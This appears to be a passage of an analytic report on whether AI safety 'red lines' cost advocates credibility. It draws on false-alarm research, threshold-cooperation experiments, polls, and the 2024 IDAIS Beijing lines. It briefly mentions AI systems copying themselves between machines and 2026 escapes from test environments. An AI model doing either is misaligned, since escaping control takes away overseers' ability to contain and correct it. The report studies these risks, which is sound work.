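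Miotti's answer is that governments shouldn't wait for the line to be crossed, or even for "another warning shot", in the words of the summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). A ban applies from the day it becomes law. This answers the objection for anyone who treats the high line as a law to pass now, but not for anyone who treats it as an alarm. It also gives up part of the high line's appeal, which is that a crossing would be obvious. Governments that have to act long before the crossing can't rely on that, and have to take the danger on trust.

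### The fear of looking like false prophets

Advocates were worrying about that trust before any of these bills existed. In 2023, when prominent scientists' warnings of extinction were widely reported, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". The contributor thought that AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and that by 2028 the warnings might look silly, the way many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of resources. Politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would then be harder to convince a second time, just as the world was entering the most dangerous period.

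Some readers disagreed. One expected AI in 2033 to be so impressive, with more progress plainly on the way, that few people would think the warnings foolish. The author accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another replied that impressive and useful systems would look harmless, and that people would accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful. So far the first prediction has held up better. Although no catastrophe followed the warnings of 2023, legislators were taking them more seriously by autumn 2026. But 2028 has not arrived, and the contributor was mainly worried about progress being slower than it has been.

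A later post on the same forum tested the accusation. The journalist Kevin Roose had said that AI safety advocates had a crying wolf problem, because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The post's author asked people on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI disaster that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, as the author admitted, since most people who saw the request were probably sympathetic. But the best-known warnings of 2023 did not give dates for a catastrophe either. Geoffrey Hinton had said that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, and nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043.

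The author did find some lines that were set too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ operations. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above that level, and nothing terrible had come of it. The author called the low threshold a mistake that adds to the crying-wolf effect, but insisted that proposing a rule at some level is different from predicting disaster there. Most safety rules are like this. For example, a town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour does not expect every driver at 31 to crash.

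People find that distinction harder to keep in mind when advocates call the limit a red line. If a system passes it and no disaster follows, a listener can reasonably ask why advocates were so worried.

The author advised emphasising uncertainty and saying that a proposed rule guards against a possible catastrophe. One commenter objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. They thought the loss of credibility would mostly be among technical people, whose opinion matters less than that of voters and officials. They put the chance of doom at about 90 percent and were willing to look foolish if it didn't happen. Another commenter quoted Zvi Mowshowitz's parody of the critics, in which they see no wolves, ask why anyone wants a boy to watch the sheep in case one appears, and tell him to stop crying wolf.

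### What one harmless crossing costs

When a system crosses a red line and nothing bad happens, the amount of trust an advocate loses depends on what they said about the line. A small calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how much this matters.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an advocate is reliable. A system then crosses the advocate's line and no visible harm follows. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new odds that the advocate is reliable are

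new odds = old odds × P(no harm if reliable) / P(no harm if unreliable)

An unreliable advocate draws lines that have little connection to danger, so the listener puts the chance that no harm follows a crossing at 99%. For a reliable advocate, that chance depends on how the advocate described the line. It is 90% if they called it an early warning and 30% if they called it the brink of catastrophe.

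| How the advocate described the line | Belief after one harmless crossing | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning (90% against 99%) | 48% | 45% | 38% |
| Brink of catastrophe (30% against 99%) | 23% | 8% | under 1% |

One harmless crossing of an early-warning line is almost no evidence about whether an advocate is reliable, because reliable and unreliable advocates both expected it. Twelve or thirteen such crossings would damage trust as much as a single false claim about the brink. The lost trust is also easier to regain. If harm followed the sixth crossing, the listener's belief that the advocate is reliable would jump from 38% to 86%, because the listener thinks harm is ten times as likely if the advocate is reliable.

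An advocate's credibility therefore depends less on the height of a line than on the claim attached to it. Advocates lose little trust over low lines if they describe them modestly. High lines usually come with the strongest claims, so mistakes about them damage trust the most. If campaigners spent years linking superintelligence to extinction, then announced that a system had met the "match or exceed" definition, and little changed over the following year, they would be in the bottom row of the table. But a modest claim, such as that harm is 10% likely, gives listeners less reason to act.

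The calculation also assumes that listeners hear the claim the advocate made. News reports tend to drop caveats, as the 2023 contributor noted, so the public can hear an early warning as a claim that disaster is imminent. Listeners may also blame a whole movement for the claims of its loudest members. But one new model can cross several lines at once, and treating those crossings as separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate the loss of trust. Experiments on false alarms can test whether people revise their beliefs in anything like this way.

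The calculation covers whether people believe the advocate, but it leaves out what Manheim cares about most, which is that people also learn from each ignored crossing that nobody will act. If a listener starts with no idea how often governments respond to crossings, and treats every rate as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a response to the next crossing at 1/(n + 2) after n crossings without one. That chance falls from 50% at the start to 33% after one ignored crossing and 14% after five. Careful wording does not slow this decline. Officials who expect other governments to do nothing also have less reason to act first, so the expectation can help make itself true. A few high lines would at least produce fewer crossings for people to learn from.

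Laplace's formula assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every crossing, and von Wendt could fairly object to that. Most of the lines on Manheim's list had no draft law behind them and no regulator to report a crossing to. Five failures under those conditions are weak evidence about a sixth crossing for which a government has already passed a law and appointed someone to enforce it.

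## Experiments on false alarms and uncertain thresholds

Weather forecasters worried about losing the public's trust long before AI safety advocates did. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period named. Many forecasters fear that false alarms will make people stop listening, and researchers have looked for this "cry wolf effect" in laboratories and in places where tornadoes and hurricanes threatened. Economists have also studied whether people cooperate to avoid a dangerous threshold when they don't know where it is.

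### False alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known early work on false alarms, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time, on measures such as heart rate. However, these experiments measured fear, whereas a government that hears a warning about AI has to decide whether to pay for a precaution.

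An experiment in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), comes closer to that choice. LeClerc asked students at the University of Washington to run a road maintenance company for 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 percent, because 20 percent of $5,000 is $1,000.

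Each night a computer program advised most of the students whether to salt. For some groups it recommended salt whenever the chance of a freeze reached 10 percent, and for others the threshold was 20, 30 or 40 percent. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. LeClerc recruited 388 students and analysed 354, after dropping those who had salted every night or did not seem to take the task seriously.

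The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights, so LeClerc's counts of the program's warnings and false alarms determine how many freezes it missed.

| Chance of a freeze at which the program recommended salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed | Money left after following every recommendation | Students' average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 |
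| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 | 2.76 |

Raising the threshold for a warning is roughly what supporters of high lines recommend. In this experiment, it increased trust by less than half a point on a six-point scale and did not make the warnings more effective. Students followed the advice about equally well at the 20 and 30 percent settings. At 40 percent, where the program missed 11 of the 18 freezes, their choices matched the advice no more often than those of students who had not seen it.

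The table also shows that someone who followed the overly cautious program, at 10 percent, would have finished $1,000 behind the best result, while someone who followed the program that waited for 40 percent would have finished $15,000 behind. However, students in the 10 percent group trusted the program least and made the worst decisions.

Even the best advice in the experiment was a false alarm 64 percent of the time. This happens whenever a precaution costs much less than the loss it prevents. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is at least C/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost, a warning is justified at a probability of 1 percent, and 99 out of 100 warnings at that level will be false alarms. Advocates who think an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a delay should therefore expect most of their well-judged warnings to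 look wrong afterwards.

### Adding a probability

Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of a freeze. At the 20 percent setting, this raised their average trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although the difference could have arisen by chance. They also followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. LeClerc concluded that giving a probability works better than issuing fewer warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) reached the same conclusion in the published paper, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

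This is encouraging for advocates who state their uncertainty, and it fits the earlier Bayesian example, in which modest claims led to little loss of trust. But even among students who saw a probability, trust was lower in the groups that received more false alarms.

Probabilities can also discourage people from acting. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting roads was the better choice when the chance of a freeze was between about 17 and 23 percent. Students who saw those probabilities salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Advocates who make modest claims may also discourage people from acting.

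The students were about 19 on average and were playing for small prizes. They also learned every night whether the warning had been right.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The strongest evidence for a cry wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries.

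They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. This result is discouraging for advocates choosing between low and high lines, because it suggests that neither has a clear advantage.

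The Weather Service later put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. A survey after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which killed 158 people, found that many residents had become complacent about sirens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that from 2011 to 2015 the share of false alarms fell from 73 percent to 70 percent, and the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected in advance fell from 75 percent to 58 percent. The new emphasis led forecasters to miss many more tornadoes while the false alarm rate improved only slightly, though one emergency manager in Minnesota was not very worried because some of the missed tornadoes were of the weakest kind.

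Trainor and colleagues asked people how they had responded to tornado warnings, which Simmons and Sutter had not observed. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 people in counties where forecasters had just issued a tornado warning or a tornado had struck, finishing each set of interviews within a month. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. By the study's coefficients, a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher went with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering. The researchers believed this was the first direct statistical evidence of the link and urged readers to be cautious. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and older people and women were overrepresented.

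Other studies have found no such effect. South Carolina evacuated its coast twice in 1996, for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on how residents responded. Trainor and colleagues count it among the studies in which false alarms did not significantly affect whether people would evacuate again. In LeClerc's interpretation, the residents felt that official warnings took no account of their own circumstances and preferred to judge the risk for themselves, but they were not intolerant of false alarms.

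The largest of these surveys also found little sign of complacency. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. In the average respondent's county, about 87 percent of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false alarms, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county's false alarm rate did not predict whether respondents there had acted on a warning.

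When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it. Respondents reported feeling more relieved and grateful, but no angrier, when a tornado did not arrive. These answers may be too optimistic, because people often misjudge what they will do.

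### Why the studies disagree

This is partly because people have little idea how many warnings are false. Respondents in the southeastern survey put the share at 39 percent, less than half the true figure, and their estimates were unrelated to the record in their own county. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2. The Weather Service does not tell the public that a warning was false, so people have to work it out from what they see and hear, whereas LeClerc's students could hardly miss the false alarms.

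It is harder to explain why the real false alarm rate predicted behaviour in one survey but not the other. People might become less responsive without counting the false alarms. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as having weaker tornadoes. Most rates in the Southeast were so high that a few more false alarms may have made no difference.

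People's impressions of how accurate warnings are matter in their own right. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Lim and colleagues also found that people who considered the warnings accurate were more likely to have acted. But people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted too, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously notice more false alarms.

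In the same survey, people's estimates of how often alarms were false had almost no relation to how accurate they thought the warnings were. Many seem to accept that a warning can be reasonable even if no tornado comes. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition of a false alarm, 41 percent described a justified warning about something that then failed to happen. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of these accused forecasters of lying. Advocates would like the public to see a harmless crossing of a red line as the first kind of false alarm. Research on drivers' warning systems, cited in LeClerc's review, linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise their cause. An advocate who explains why a crossing did no harm, for example because the test machines were deliberately easy to break into, may therefore lose less trust than one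 who stays silent.

The studies also measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues recorded what people said they had done in a recent storm, and Ripberger and colleagues asked about a hypothetical one. Evacuating for a hurricane can take days and cost hundreds of dollars, while going down to the basement takes a few minutes, so the same loss of trust could change one decision but not the other.

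Warnings also differ in whether they include a probability. Those in the tornado studies gave only an instruction to take shelter. Ugarov (2023) projected that stating tornado warnings as probabilities would reduce expected deaths, but the laboratory evidence suggests that the benefit would depend on whether people act when the probability is low.

These studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce trust and sometimes reduce action, but by less than the fable implies. The effect is clearest when false alarms are very frequent and people learn each time that the alarm was false.

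### Cooperation when nobody knows where the threshold is

The tornado studies looked at how individuals decide whether to believe a warning. AI companies and governments have a further problem, because each may believe the warning and still hope that others will pay for the precautions. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of problem with climate change in mind.

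Volunteers in groups of ten each received money, part of which they could contribute to a common effort. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost a large sum. Players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but pledges were not binding.

When the players knew where the threshold was, most groups contributed enough to avoid the loss. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not exactly how large the loss would be. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. They still agreed on targets but contributed too little to avoid the loss.

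A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten players can each pay into a fund, and each loses €20 if the fund falls short of its target. Suppose everyone knows that the target is €100 and each player has agreed to pay €10. Anyone who holds back €1 then loses €20, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as they expect the others to pay.

Now suppose the fund might need any amount between €50 and €150, all equally likely. Within that range, each extra euro reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €2 to the group, because ten people each avoid a 1 percent chance of losing €20. The group would therefore do best to pay the full €150, or €15 each. But each extra euro is worth only 20 cents to the person who pays it, so every player is better off keeping it.

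The incentive changes if the players can narrow the range. If each player stands to lose L and the range is w euros wide, a player who pays one more euro gains L/w on average, so paying is in the player's own interest only if L/w is greater than 1. With a loss of €20, the range has to be narrower than €20. If the fund needs between €95 and €105, each euro is worth €2 to the person who pays it, and the agreement can hold.

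Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a second experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), by varying how much the players knew about the threshold. They found a dividing line like the one in the example. When the range of possible thresholds was wide, groups almost inevitably failed. When it was narrow enough, the players trusted each other more and often avoided the loss. A group could therefore learn a good deal about the threshold and still fail if the range remained too wide.

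### What the threshold games imply for red lines

Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, or whether there is a sharp threshold. If companies and governments behave like the players in the games, they will therefore tend to announce shared goals and then do too little to meet them. Research that estimates where the danger starts might help more than vivid descriptions of how bad it would be, but only if it narrows the range a lot.

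Campaigners can't solve this problem by drawing a precise red line. In the games, the threshold itself causes the loss, but nothing automatically happens to a company that crosses a line campaigners chose, and every company knows this. Companies also learn nothing new from the line about where the danger lies.

Adding a penalty can make a line effective when the line alone would not be. Suppose that, in the simplified game, a government fines every player €20 unless the fund reaches €150. The players still don't know where the disaster begins, but they know where the fine begins, and it is worth paying €15 each to avoid it. This supports Manheim's demand for enforcement and suggests that a low line with a credible penalty could work, since companies could respond to the penalty without agreeing about the danger. However, governments can delay a fine or negotiate over it, whereas in the experiments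 the loss followed automatically from the rules.

In other ways the games are probably easier than the real situation. All the players knew a threshold existed and that they would suffer equally if the group failed. Nobody could get rich by holding back while the others paid. An AI company that keeps going while its rivals pause may gain customers and investment, and its managers may believe no threshold is near. However, a few companies and governments account for most frontier AI development and deal with each other repeatedly, which might make cooperation easier for them than for strangers in a laboratory.

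### Why a crossed red line differs from a false alarm

Unlike a false tornado warning, a crossed red line means the predicted event happened. Someone who warned in 2022 that AI would soon copy itself between machines was right about that. It is still uncertain whether the ability is dangerous, and one quiet year after the crossing is little evidence either way.

Listeners may still treat the crossing as a false alarm. The false alarm studies can't show how often they would, because their participants never saw a forecaster correctly predict a storm that then seemed to do less damage than forecast. Hurricanes that land but do little harm would be a closer comparison than hurricanes that turn away.

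Anyone who hears a tornado warning can also protect themselves by going to the basement, whatever the neighbours do. A red line is meant to make a government or a company act, and ordinary people can only support a policy or complain. When nothing happens after a red line is crossed, people may conclude, as Manheim fears, that nobody will act. The smoke-filled room that Yudkowsky described is closer to this situation, because the students there were reacting to other people's calm. None of the false alarm studies separates the effect of a warning that proved unnecessary from the effect of seeing everyone ignore it.

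Some of the Weather Service's warnings come true, which gives it another advantage over AI safety advocates. A quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, and people in counties with no tornadoes see the destruction elsewhere on television. Advocates who warn of human extinction can't point to an earlier extinction. They may be able to point to smaller incidents, such as the escapes from test environments in 2026, but only if their earlier warnings covered such events. This is a reason to draw some red lines whose crossing would cause visible but limited harm.

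Publicity could make the cry wolf effect stronger for AI than it is for tornadoes. Few people know how many tornado warnings are false, but campaigners have good reason to announce that a system has crossed their line. If they announced a crossing every few months, the public would be more like LeClerc's students, who received constant feedback, than like the residents of Alabama. But the students saw dozens of false alarms in a single session, and the public might barely notice a few crossings spread over several years.

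No published experiment seems to have tested AI red lines directly. Researchers have run experiments on messages about AI risk, but these don't show what happens to an advocate's credibility after a system crosses a line the advocate drew. A suitable experiment would show participants a red line, tell them that a system had crossed it, and then give everyone the same new warning. Researchers would vary how the advocate had described the line, whether any harm followed, and whether a government responded, then measure how far participants believed the new warning and whether they supported a law. If the description made the most difference, advocates could protect their credibility by choosing their words carefully. If the government's response made the most difference, careful wording would do little good, and advocates would have a strong reason to secure a government commitment to act before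 publishing a line.

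## What experts and the public say in surveys

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public that question either. They have asked people whether they want AI development to stop and whom they trust to manage it, and researchers have asked specialists what should happen when a system crosses a red line.

### What 166 experts wanted

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and five co-authors at the OECD and Oxford published the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in August 2025. In autumn 2024 they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it, and 166 of these 379 people took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), where 1 means "somewhat agree". An earlier survey of this kind, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), drew 51 replies.

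The questionnaire used "red line" strictly, to mean "unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations". The table gives the average agreement with statements about what a company should do when a system reaches a red line or a capability threshold.

| What the company should do | Red line | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tell its board of directors | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| Tell an independent public body | 1.35 | 1.16 |
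| Tell the government | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Pause development and deployment | 1.27 | 0.83, if it cannot add adequate safeguards |

Respondents wanted a firmer response to a red line, and the gap was widest for a pause. But a similar statement, that red lines should determine whether development pauses, averaged only 0.93. About 138 people rated that statement, compared with about 115 for the one in the table, which appeared much later in a long form. People who stopped before reaching it may have been less convinced.

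Experts were less keen on telling the public, giving an average score of 0.81 to the statement that companies should disclose when a system passes any threshold. This matters to campaigners, who can't announce a crossing they haven't heard about. Private-sector respondents, who would have to make the reports, were also less enthusiastic about telling an independent body when a system passes a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else.

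Of all 98 statements, respondents agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has passed a threshold (1.56). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46), that rest on explicit arguments (1.42) and that allow for uncertainty (1.38), for instance by adding a safety margin. Both sides of the dispute over how high to set red lines can use these answers, because Manheim wants enforcement and a safety margin lowers a line. The high score for "future-proof" thresholds (1.47) is harder to interpret. The questionnaire defined the term as updating thresholds periodically to keep up with the technology. That suits a safeguard, but it also resembles moving the reservoir sign, which Manheim joked about. These statements covered thresholds of every kind, so respondents may not have had red lines in mind.

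Respondents agreed that different capabilities need different red lines (0.97). By the form's definitions, each capability could have only one red line but several tiers of capability thresholds. Respondents also supported tiered thresholds (0.90). The survey had no question about whether a red line should sit close to present ability or far beyond it. In a public consultation that the team ran alongside the survey, one participant raised a related issue about limits on computing power. The participant wrote that if the limit is too low, regulators will have to examine too many models every year, and if it is too high, it becomes "a decorative measure".

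Schuett and colleagues called their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". The sample was small, every question was optional, and respondents may have understood key terms differently. For example, some may have read "enforceable" as a description of a good threshold and others as a demand for new law. The team also didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have implied that they are. The 54 respondents who agreed to be named included Yoshua Bengio, employees of Google and Microsoft, and staff of CeSIA and the Future of Life Institute, two groups that campaign for limits on AI. All the respondents answered in 2024, so their answers don't reflect later events.

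The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of respondents put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they find acceptable.

### How many people want AI to stop

Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options people are given. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults about an immediate pause. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Ipsos questioned 1,277 for Reuters in the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)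 on 30 September.

| Source | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| The Straits Times, on the Reuters/Ipsos poll | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
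| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace, one of them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

When surveys included slowing AI down as an option, most people who wanted slower development chose it over stopping. YouGov found the same in interviews with 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

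Politico's question also made a pause easier to accept. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, the option described AI as already good enough. Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries, and support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Mentioning rivals can lower support for a pause. According to IRTAFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters wanted the United States to keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. But in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans put safe development ahead of staying in front, and 23% put staying in front first.

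Campaigners could honestly quote any of these figures. But the two pauses with an end point last until someone has shown or checked that AI is safe, and a strict red line has no such condition. The polls are therefore better evidence of support for a threshold that temporarily halts development than for a permanent ban.

People also worry more about some dangers than others. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but that includes 26% who chose "moderate". The other 37%, who called it a significant risk or almost certain, are close to the 33% in the October poll.

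When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. A red line on AI-enabled cyberattacks would therefore address a more common worry than one on superintelligence. That is a point in favour of lower lines, although people may see a high risk of something without supporting a ban on it.

### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

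Pollsters asked few questions both before and after the July attack on Hugging Face and the September resignations and warnings, so there is little survey evidence on whether these events changed many minds.

Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% said more harm. In March 2026, 55% did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,397 adults. In the poll released at the end of September, the figure was 53%.

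The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2). A two-point fall is therefore no evidence of a change, but the 11-point rise the year before is too large to be chance. Concern about this question grew before the incidents and stayed level through them.

In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Ipsos first asked in March. A three-point change could also be sampling error in polls of this size, and the August poll was already taken after the attack on Hugging Face.

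In May an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October an AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). This apparent fall in concern doesn't show that the incidents reassured people, since the two organisations recruit respondents and word questions differently.

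The summer may have changed opinions that these questions don't measure. Someone could read about rogue agents, become much more worried about them, and still give the same answer about AI in daily life. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but its March report has no earlier result to compare with this.

Concern was also high before 2026. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, Vox reported in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023). In June 2026, a month before the attack, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

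Advocates who draw a low line to alert the public are therefore mostly addressing people who already want more caution. The line could still give those people something to point to, as Grace argued, but there is little room to increase the share of people who are worried.

### Whom people believe

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and 3% had a lot. That is awkward, because company leaders and employees issued many of that month's warnings. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took Politico's results to mean that most Americans accepted what AI leaders were saying about the destruction of humanity, but the pollsters had asked how large the risk was, not whether AI leaders were believable.

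In one poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and in another, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. If both polls describe the same public, at least 37% of adults hold both views (63 + 74 − 100). This means many people fear the danger but distrust some of the best-known people who warn about it. Some may fear AI because they distrust the companies that build it.

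Public trust is not much higher in governments, which would have to enforce most red lines. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach, but voters agreed little on who should regulate AI. In another Fox News poll, reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments on AI the most, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical.

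Scientists are probably better placed. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies were among the top choices, and the companies came fourth. But this trust may not extend to scientists who work on AI. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports on research in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists and scientists in general. It attributes this to anxiety about the technology, which Republicans and Democrats share. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found little polarisation over AI itself, though Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

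Pollsters seem not to have asked how much people trust AI safety campaigners. This is a serious gap in the dispute over red lines, since the reputation at stake is mostly the campaigners'. Polls on distrust of AI companies can't fill it, because an incident that damages OpenAI's credibility might make an advocate who has spent years criticising the company more credible.

### Measuring a loss of trust

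Critics say that accounts of how AI might cause human extinction distract from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this by exposing people to such accounts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people became more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms. It adds that this result does not settle whether such warnings divert funding or regulators' attention.

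This is modestly good news for advocates, because a stark warning can raise concern without displacing other worries. But people might stay afraid of AI and still decide that the group that drew a red line exaggerates. General opinion polls wouldn't detect this either, because they measure how people feel about AI, not whether they would believe a particular group's next warning.

To measure whether advocates lose trust when a red line is crossed, researchers could pick a published line that models seem likely to reach within a year and ask a large panel how far they would believe a new warning from the group that drew it. After the crossing, they would ask the same people again. They would also need to ask who had heard about the line, who thought a system had passed it, and who expected a government to do anything the next time. The last question would separate a loss of faith in the advocate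 from the expectation of inaction, which worries Manheim more.

The panel should also rate a second group that had warned about AI without drawing a line. If trust in the first group fell from 50% to 44% while trust in the second fell from 50% to 47%, a general change of mood would account for three points of the first group's fall, and the crossing would account for at most the other three.

Ordinary polls would struggle to detect a loss of that size. In the earlier invented example, one harmless crossing reduced belief in the advocate by 2 points for an early-warning line and by 27 for a brink-of-catastrophe line. If trust across the public fell by the same amounts, two polls like Quinnipiac's would easily detect the 27-point loss but not the 2-point one, assuming everyone had heard about the crossing. If only one person in five had, the 27 points would shrink to about 5, barely more than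 the 4.7 that chance alone could produce. Detecting a 2-point loss with separate polls would take more than 7,000 people each time. Questioning the same people twice would take fewer, because the second sample couldn't happen to include more sceptics than the first.

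## What followed when earlier lines were passed

Nobody seems to have run such a panel for the lines that AI systems have already reached, so the effect on trust is mostly guesswork. It is easier to trace what governments and companies did next. Scientists drew some of the early lines but had no power to enforce them. AI companies drew others for themselves and wrote down what they would do if their systems reached them. Comparing the two is a rough way to check whether a written consequence makes a difference.

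### Five lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on its list at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

The IDAIS scientists' recommendations were not binding. The scientists wanted researchers to develop tests for each line before there was a meaningful risk of a crossing, and developers to carry the burden of proof. They also asked companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That September they met again in Venice to discuss enforcement, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) recounts. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public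 Good*, they asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines.

| What no AI system should do or be able to do | Closest evidence of a crossing by December 2026 | Main dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
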